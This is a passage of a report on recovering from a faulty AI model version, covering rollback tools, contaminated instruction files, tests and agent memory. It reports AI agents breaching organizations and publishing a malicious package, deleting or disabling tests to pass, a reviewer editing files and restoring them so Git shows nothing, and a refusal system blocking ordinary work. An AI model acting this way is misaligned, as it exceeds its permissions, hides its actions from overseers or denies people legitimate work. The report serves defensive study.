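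Two of the method's assumptions may not hold for a faulty agent. Kim assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs, so an agent with administrator rights should not be able to write to them. He also assumes that users promptly notice faults with wide effects. If they don't, the system has to re-run much of its history and ask people to settle many conflicts. A fault that lasts seven weeks at a busy firm is close to the worst case.

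Re-execution also depends on programs giving the same result from the same input. The billing program in the example does, but a language model often doesn't. If a sound agent later read the incorrect report and wrote a budget from it, running that agent again might produce a budget that differs in ways unrelated to the error. The log can still identify the budget as affected and show what the agent read. A person should correct the budget, or at least compare the version from the rerun with the original.

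Most firms also have more than one machine. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) extends Retro to follow dependencies from one computer to another and repair the network connections between them, but the system it describes is an early prototype. A firm whose agents work across several cloud services would also need each provider's logs, and a provider is unlikely to let customers roll back and re-run part of its service.

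### How agent systems handle undo now

A system can delay an agent's actions until the whole task has passed a check, instead of repairing them later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Changes to files go into a separate copy that only the agent sees. Messages, web requests and other outward actions wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the program examines everything together, including which information each action drew on, and either releases it all or discards it all.

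Checking the whole task catches problems that don't show up in any single step. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarize the log and prepare a message to its colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message could include the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for and wrote their own versions of the rival defences.

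The paper's rollback test is more relevant to a clean-up. The test ran each of five scripted failures three times, undid the failed step and checked whether the task could continue.

| Method | Median time for rollback | Median differences left | Tasks that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
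| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restored the files it tracked but left others that the agent had created. Adding the clean command removed most of those, but this still failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon's measured speed advantage is partly due to leaving out the time it spends before anything fails, when it does much of its work. With the failed step and the final check included, Cordon took 179 ms and the Git methods took 100 to 111 ms.

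On ordinary tasks, Cordon did about as well as an unprotected agent. Approval requests slowed the risky workflows. When a user approved everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

Some outward actions can't be held back until the end of a task. For example, an agent may have to ask a supplier for a price before it can choose a product. Cordon is also limited to tools whose effects it can observe. Once it has released an action, it doesn't try to reverse it but keeps a record for audit or compensation. The record shows where the action went, what information it drew on and whether it was sent.

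This record may be the most valuable part of Cordon when a model version turns out to be faulty weeks later. By then the firm will have released most of the version's actions, because each task looked acceptable at the time, but it will have a list of them. Otherwise it would have to piece that list together from several services' logs. The record also reduces the risk of paying twice after a restart, because Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through.

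*STRATUS*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses a group of agents to detect, diagnose and repair failures in cloud services. Kang and colleagues describe a system that makes each repair in a limited transaction and records the executed actions on a stack. If a repair makes the service's condition worse according to a single severity score, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack, newest first, and the agents try something else.

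*STRATUS* reports results at least 1.5 times as good as earlier agents' on benchmark suites, and attributes its success on the harder problems to the ability to undo and retry. The undo happens within minutes, before other people have built on the repair. After six weeks, other people would have made hundreds of changes on top of the newest actions on the stack.

The severity score is also a weak point. The agent raised the invented firm's database timeout to get rid of an error message, so a score based on the number of errors would have improved and the system would have kept the change.

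POLAR refuses any action for which it can't find a good enough way to undo the effects. Kang and colleagues tested it on six models and three kinds of customer service. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models handling flight bookings, but often lowered it for stronger models. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Refusing every action that is hard to undo prevents some mistakes, but it also blocks ordinary work such as sending parcels and refunding customers. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

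Evidence from real operations is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that support for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of agent applications in production. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that undoes outside effects. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it required, after the agent's state had been corrupted. Their choice of searches is unlikely to explain the shortage, because most of them targeted rollback and related topics.

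### Keys that outlived the patch

A fault in Debian's version of OpenSSL, a library that programs use for encryption, shows how long such effects can last when many owners have to act. In September 2006 a Debian developer removed some code that had caused warnings in a memory-checking tool. That code also supplied nearly all the randomness for new encryption keys. Afterwards, keys of a given type and size varied only with the number the operating system gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 values. An attacker could therefore generate every possible key of that type and size in advance.

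Debian announced the flaw and released a fix on 13 May 2008. The fix stopped the library from producing new bad keys but left the existing ones in use, just as a model rollback stops an agent from making new errors but leaves its earlier ones in place. People had also copied keys and certificates to machines that had never run Debian, so updating every Debian computer would not have found them all.

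The weak keys were much easier to identify than most suspect code. There were so few possible keys that Debian could publish lists of the weak ones, and an administrator could check a key without knowing where it came from. Debian's SSH update refused weak user keys that it recognized and offered to replace a server's own weak keys.

The lists still missed DSA keys that were sound when created but had later been used for signing on a flawed computer. Each DSA signature needs a fresh random number, so signing on such a computer could make a sound key unsafe. Debian warned users to treat every DSA key used for signing or authentication on an affected system as compromised. Administrators couldn't identify these keys by inspecting them. They had to know where each key had been used, and few people had kept such records.

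Replacing the keys went slowly. For *When Private Keys Are Public* (2009), Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak certificates. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's key, kept issuing certificates for weak keys long after the announcement, although they could have checked each key against a list.

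Heninger and colleagues scanned most of the public internet for *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012) and still found Debian's weak keys on 4,147 web servers and other TLS hosts, or 0.03% of those they scanned, and on 53,141 SSH hosts, or 0.52%. Tens of thousands of machines were therefore still using the keys more than three years after a free fix, a public warning and a list of every weak key were available. The two studies covered different machines, so their percentages don't give a precise rate of decline.

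A leaked password is easier to deal with, because its owner can cancel it. The firm creates a new password, moves every program to it and then disables the old one. If somebody may already be using the old password, the firm disables it first. Disabling it doesn't undo anything an outsider did with it, so the firm also has to check its logs for the period between the leak and the replacement.

### A package on other people's machines

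On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, also published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

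Withdrawing the model does not remove a package that is already public. Removing the package from the index prevents new installations from there, but copies remain on the machines that have downloaded it and may remain on sites that mirror the index. Whoever cleans up has to find and warn the owners of those machines, because only the owners can check what the package did there and replace any passwords it could have read.

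How much work this takes depends on the machine. Some security companies automatically run new packages on isolated computers that they erase afterwards, so they would have almost nothing to repair. A developer's laptop usually holds keys to several other systems, and its owner has to replace all the keys unless there is good evidence that the package never read them.

Fifteen installations are few enough that somebody can contact each owner individually, which would have been impossible with Debian's weak keys. The numbers differ mainly because of how soon somebody noticed the problem. Each further installation adds an owner whom the model's developer can warn but can't force to act.

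### The invented firm outside its repository

Suppose the faulty version's agents also made 20,000 tool calls outside the invented firm's repository during the 47 days, and the harness logged each one with its session identifier. Suppose also that 9% of these actions were wrong, the same rate used earlier for the code. All these figures are assumptions.

| Class | Calls | Probably wrong | Work for the firm |
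|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 18,000 | Not applicable | None, unless a session passed the data on |
| Exactly undoable | 1,600 | 144 | Check each for 5 minutes: 133 hours |
| Open to a compensating action | 380 | 34 | Half an hour for each wrong one: 17 hours |
| Irreversible | 20 | All treated as harmful | Two hours for each: 40 hours |

The firm should start with the 20 irreversible actions, which in this example all exposed a password or key. Engineers can replace a password or key without first establishing whether anyone misused it, and each day they wait gives an outsider more time to use it.

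Suppose the log contains the earlier value for 108 of the 144 wrong settings, and nobody has changed 81 of those 108 since. A script can restore these 81 with a conditional command like the one for the number of servers. People have to deal with the other 63, because somebody has already changed 27 of them again and nobody recorded the earlier value of the remaining 36.

Correcting all 34 wrong refunds and messages may not be worth the cost. If chasing a €20 refund takes half an hour of staff time, which costs €25, it makes little sense, and it may also annoy the customer. The firm might decide to recover only the larger amounts and send corrections where a message contained something false.

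The total is about 190 hours, plus the time for the 63 settings, compared with 1,324 hours for the code review. It is this low only because the firm can trace the session identifiers to the model version. If the log showed that an agent had made each change but not which version, and the other versions made calls at the same rate, the firm would have to check about 5,300 settings instead of 1,600, which would take 444 hours, and replace 67 passwords instead of 20.

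## Cleaning the documents, prompts, tests and tools that the next model reads

Before a restored model starts a task, the harness gives it the repository's instruction file, the prompt for its job, the descriptions of its tools and often notes from earlier sessions. The model then opens the code and documents the task involves. If the faulty version wrote any of this text, the restored model will usually treat it as the firm's own guidance.

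Suppose the invented firm's faulty version raised the database timeout from 5 seconds to 60 and also added a line to the instruction file giving 60 seconds as the firm's standard. Engineers find the setting during their review and change it back to 5, but they leave the line in the instruction file. A week later, an agent on the restored version sets up a new service, follows the instruction file and uses 60. It may also change the old service's timeout back to 60. The agent's commits carry the restored version's label, so a search for the faulty version's work won't find the error.

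### Who reads each kind of artifact

| Artifact | Who reads it | How an error in it spreads | Under version control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Every agent session in the repository | Agents apply it as a house rule | Yes, except personal copies |
| Prompt | One kind of agent, in every conversation | The agent repeats it to each customer | Often not |
| Tool and its description | Any agent choosing a tool | Agents call the tool when they shouldn't | The code usually, the tool list often not |
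| Saved skill | Agents with a matching task | Agents repeat a bad procedure | Only if the firm keeps it in a repository |
| Agent memory | Later sessions | Agents take an old note as a current fact | Seldom |
| Runbook | Staff and agents during an outage | Readers follow it under time pressure | Page history only |
| Code comment | Anyone editing the file | Readers believe it or copy its example | Yes |
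| Test | The build system, and agents fixing failures | It passes wrong code or fails correct code | Yes |

Instruction files, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, are short, but the model reads them in every session, so one wrong sentence can do a lot of damage. Changes to them are easy to trace in Git. Some developers keep a second instruction file on their own machine, which a search of the repository will miss.

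A skill is a saved procedure, usually a page of instructions with a few scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to match. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may turn one successful run into a skill and reuse it where it doesn't fit. If the faulty version saved the skill, it may also have been wrong about whether the run succeeded.

Models choose a tool mainly by its description, so a working script with a bad description can still cause harm. If the invented firm's log-deletion script is described only as a way to free disk space, an agent dealing with a full disk may delete logs that the firm needs to trace the fault.

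Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the program ignores but a model still reads. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor with commented-out defective code nearby. Both tools produced more defective code, and the defective share reached 58.17% in the worst case. They copied whole defects and also completed partial ones. Telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 21.84%. An engineer who finds a faulty function should therefore delete it rather than comment it out, since Git keeps the old text.

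### How flawed code affects a sound model

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how the security of existing code affects the code an agent adds. The researchers created 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, an agent had to fill in the same missing piece of code, where a programmer had once made a memory-safety mistake such as failing to check the length of some input. The tasks differed only in similar code elsewhere in the repository, which was mostly secure in one and mostly insecure in the other. The researchers then compiled each program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

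All five agents produced a smaller share of secure solutions when the surrounding code was insecure, including the newest models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

When three of the agents were asked to review their own vulnerable solutions, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases they cited similar code elsewhere. But they seldom volunteered a warning. Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and GPT-6 Astra for none.

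Sun and colleagues also tested how short instructions affect this gap. Telling the agents to follow the repository's structure and style widened it to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. These instructions were in the task prompt, but they would probably have a similar effect in an instruction file, which the model reads in every session. "Match the existing style" is a common and sensible rule, but a firm might want to suspend it until the code is clean.

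Flaws spread much less when the agent didn't need the surrounding code. In another 96 tasks, three agents wrote a new web application alongside finished, unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were correct and secure was only 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no existing applications. Existing applications with flaws that couldn't occur in the new one made little consistent difference, so bad code doesn't seem to make a model careless in general. The warning about existing bugs brought Opus 5 back to its normal level but didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol.

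The researchers picked the C and C++ tasks because similar code existed nearby, and they rewrote some of that code to make the contrast clear, so the 35-point gap is not an estimate for the average change. Secure code nearby raised the web results by 4.4 points, so repairs bring a benefit as well as removing a danger. The warning reduced that benefit too, which suggests that it made the agents rely less on all existing code, good or bad.

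### Tests that approve the mistake

Tests need separate treatment because the firm uses them to judge everything else. Suppose the invented firm has to round half a cent up, so that €0.125 becomes €0.13. The faulty version wrote a function that returns €0.12 and a test that checks for €0.12, so the test passes. If the restored model later corrects the function, the test will fail, and the model may well change the function back.

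*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains this as a common-mode failure, in which the code and the test agree because both come from the same misunderstanding. The paper adds that a builder can implement everything correctly but test only the cases it had in mind. The firm would then get no warning when a later change breaks the untested cases.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often tests encode a bug as expected behaviour. Eleven models from 2025 wrote tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, and the researchers ran every test on both the buggy and the corrected code. They also had the models describe what each method should do and then write tests from that description.

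| What the model saw | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Adding a description hardly helped while the buggy code was in view. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from correct code also tended to write the most misleading tests from buggy code, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. But more than 90% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the corrected code, so deleting every test the faulty version wrote would mostly remove good tests.

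Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found a similar effect with five models, most of them small. Tests caught 14% of faults when the model wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them from the task description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced nearly twice as many tests when it questioned and revised its own tests with the code in view, but found fewer faults.

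Whoever replaces a suspect test should write the new one from the original request, without reading the suspect code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* argues that a second agent helps only if it hasn't read the first agent's code, explanation or tests. It leaves open whether the second agent should also run on a different model.

New tests can be wrong too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote sets of tests from a specification alone. A correct program written by people passed only 30% of GPT-5.6's sets and 56% of Fable 5's. When existing code fails a new test, a person has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

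Models can also mistake an error in reference material for a requirement. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a web page from a screenshot, which had captured an animated counter partway through its count, at "104+". The agent wrote "104+" into the page as fixed text. The paper reports only two such cases, too few to estimate how common they are.

A firm can sort many of the suspect tests by running them on older code. A test for a bug fix should fail on the code from before the fix. If it passes, it doesn't check the fix. Agents seldom make this comparison themselves. They did so in only 23 of the 321 cases examined in *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same program in stages. An agent's own passing tests are also weak evidence that its code works. When an agent ended a stage with its own tests passing, its work passed the benchmark's hidden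 tests 52.7% of the time, and 24.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed. Agents didn't notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

The firm also has to look for missing tests, which it can find by comparing the current list of tests with the list from the day before the faulty version started work. *Introducing Consort* (2026) cites research in which agents disabled or deleted tests to make the rest pass. It also cites evidence that agents use more stand-ins than human developers do. A stand-in hid the error in the invented firm's accounts export.

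### Notes from earlier sessions

Agent memory is harder to clean because few firms keep it in a repository. Ding and colleagues describe how a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence if the retrieval system ranks it higher. A false note from an attacker or a faulty model can also stay unused for weeks and then affect an unrelated session. The survey lists these as possible failures but doesn't measure how often each one happens.

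Deleting the false note may not remove the error, because many systems condense old notes into summaries, and a summary can keep the error after the note is gone. If the system records which notes each summary draws on, the firm can delete the affected summary and have a sound model write a new one from the remaining notes. Otherwise, restoring a snapshot from before the fault is probably safer, though the firm will lose the later notes.

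Some of the notes may be worth saving. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that go back to an earlier point in a task. The system discards claims about the current state of the world but keeps the goal, how the environment behaves, what the agent has already tried, and why the last attempt failed. The agent has to recheck any observation that depended on an action the system has since undone. The method raised average success rates on three benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives.

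At the invented firm, a note that `invoice_total` returns cents becomes false when an engineer reverts the commit that introduced cents. A note that the test suite takes ten minutes is probably still true, and anyone can check it. Yu and colleagues deal with a working model that made a mistake, but when the model itself was faulty, its explanations of why something failed are also suspect. Those explanations are often the hardest notes to check.

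### When the output becomes training data

Errors can also reach later models through training. Developers train models on large amounts of public code, which now includes a lot of code that earlier models wrote.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 known bugs from Java projects. They gave each model only the code before the buggy line and had it write the next line. GPT-4o reproduced the buggy line exactly 152 times and the corrected line 151 times. Of its completions that were closer to the bug than to the fix, 83% were exact copies of the bug. The lowest share among the seven models was 15%, for Gemma-7B.

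The researchers conclude that the models had memorized the bug, because the text the models received did not contain it. Some matches may be coincidence, since programmers and models may be prone to the same mistakes. The models are also old by now, and researchers have used and copied this set of bugs for years, so models probably memorize ordinary bugs less. Still, GPT-4o produced the bug as often as the fix, even though these projects had published their fixes long before.

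A revert does little about this problem, because the old commit stays in the public history, where anyone collecting training data can find it. Rewriting the history removes the commit from one repository but not from copies of it. A firm with private code has less to worry about if its supplier doesn't train on customers' data.

Developers' public accounts of data cleaning are usually brief. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its methods. It also lists data generated inside the company as a source, so a model can learn from an earlier one even if the earlier model's code is never published. Deduplication reduces the number of copies of a bug, but neither method is likely to detect an error in well-written code, such as a function that rounds the wrong way.

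Guo and colleagues want developers to remove buggy code from training sets. Sun and colleagues suggest training models on tasks where the existing code is insecure, so that the models learn when not to follow it. Sun and colleagues' approach seems more practical because it doesn't require finding every bad line first.

### What to clean first

The cleaning should start with whatever affects the most future work:

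1. **Instruction files, prompts, tool descriptions, skills and memory.** These are short and shape every new session, including the sessions in which agents help with the rest of the cleaning. The firm can usually restore the versions from before the faulty model's first day and then add back later changes by people.
2. **Tests.** Engineers will rely on them to check every later repair.
3. **Documents.** Runbooks for outages come before other pages, since nobody has time to question them at three in the morning.
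4. **Code and its comments.** This takes by far the longest, and by now the reviewers have trustworthy instructions and tests.

Urgent dangers are an exception. An exposed password or a tool that deletes data can't wait for its turn.

People should do the first step themselves, because the harness will normally load the instruction file before an agent can start cleaning it.

Whoever checks a fact needs a source outside the suspect set. For the database timeout, that could be the setting from before the fault, the database supplier's manual or a measurement of how long connections take. The runbook, a comment and the instruction file may all give 60 seconds, but if the faulty version wrote all three, they count as one source. An unaffected model can do some of this checking in a fresh session, using a folder without the suspect files.

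The firm should also tell a reviewing model what to look for. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 212 programming tasks in which the original developer had introduced a defect that somebody fixed later. The models completed the task and avoided the defect in 6% to 25% of cases. Once the researchers described the defect, the models resolved 91.2% on average. Popular code-review skills didn't help. Prompting for more foresight raised Opus 5's score by 11 points but often made models worse at the task itself.

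A request can name an error and still follow the earlier advice against leading questions, as long as it doesn't imply that the error is there. For instance, it can ask whether each function returns euros or cents.

### What a clean repository leaves out

After all this, an engineer may run `git status`, which lists differences between the files in the working folder and the last commit. A clean result doesn't prove that no file was edited after that commit. *An AI code reviewer can change the evidence* (The Daily AI Pulse, October 2026) relays the account of yiliang114, a contributor to the coding agent Qwen Code. In three of four test runs, a reviewing model edited a source file to see what would happen and then restored the original text. Git showed no change at the end of any run.

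Other review agents were working in the same folder at the time. One of them could have read the altered file and judged code that was never in the commit, though nobody has shown that this happened. This is one person's account of four runs, so we can't tell from it how common the behaviour is. But the check does have a gap, and comparing the files' hashes before and after would miss the edit for the same reason.

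The Daily AI Pulse recommends that reviewers read files directly from a fixed commit:

```
git show <commit>:<path>
```

Agents should run any experiments in a separate copy. The firm has to enforce both rules in the harness, because an instruction in a prompt doesn't stop an agent from opening the shared file.

Git also can't check the prompts in the invented firm's database, the notes in an agent's memory or the instruction files on laptops. A more useful test is to start a session on the restored version, save all the text that the harness sends to the model before the first task, and trace each part to its origin. Any part that nobody can trace belongs in the suspect set.

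### The invented firm's reading list

Suppose the invented firm's agents routinely read 60 short texts, including instruction files, prompts, skills and tool descriptions. If each text takes 15 minutes to check, two engineers can check them all in a day.

Suppose instead that the firm leaves them until it has reviewed the code, which takes a little over three weeks. Sound versions would write about 3,900 new changes in that time. If 2% of these, or 78, involve security-critical code whose closest existing example is flawed, the average gap that Sun and colleagues found implies about 28 new defects. An instruction to follow the existing style would raise that to between 30 and 43, and a warning or a security reminder would lower it to between 9 and 25. The 2% is a guess, and the gaps come from tasks chosen to show the effect, so the real numbers could be much lower.

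All of these defects would be in changes labelled with versions the firm trusts, so none would be among the 2,648 changes on its review list.
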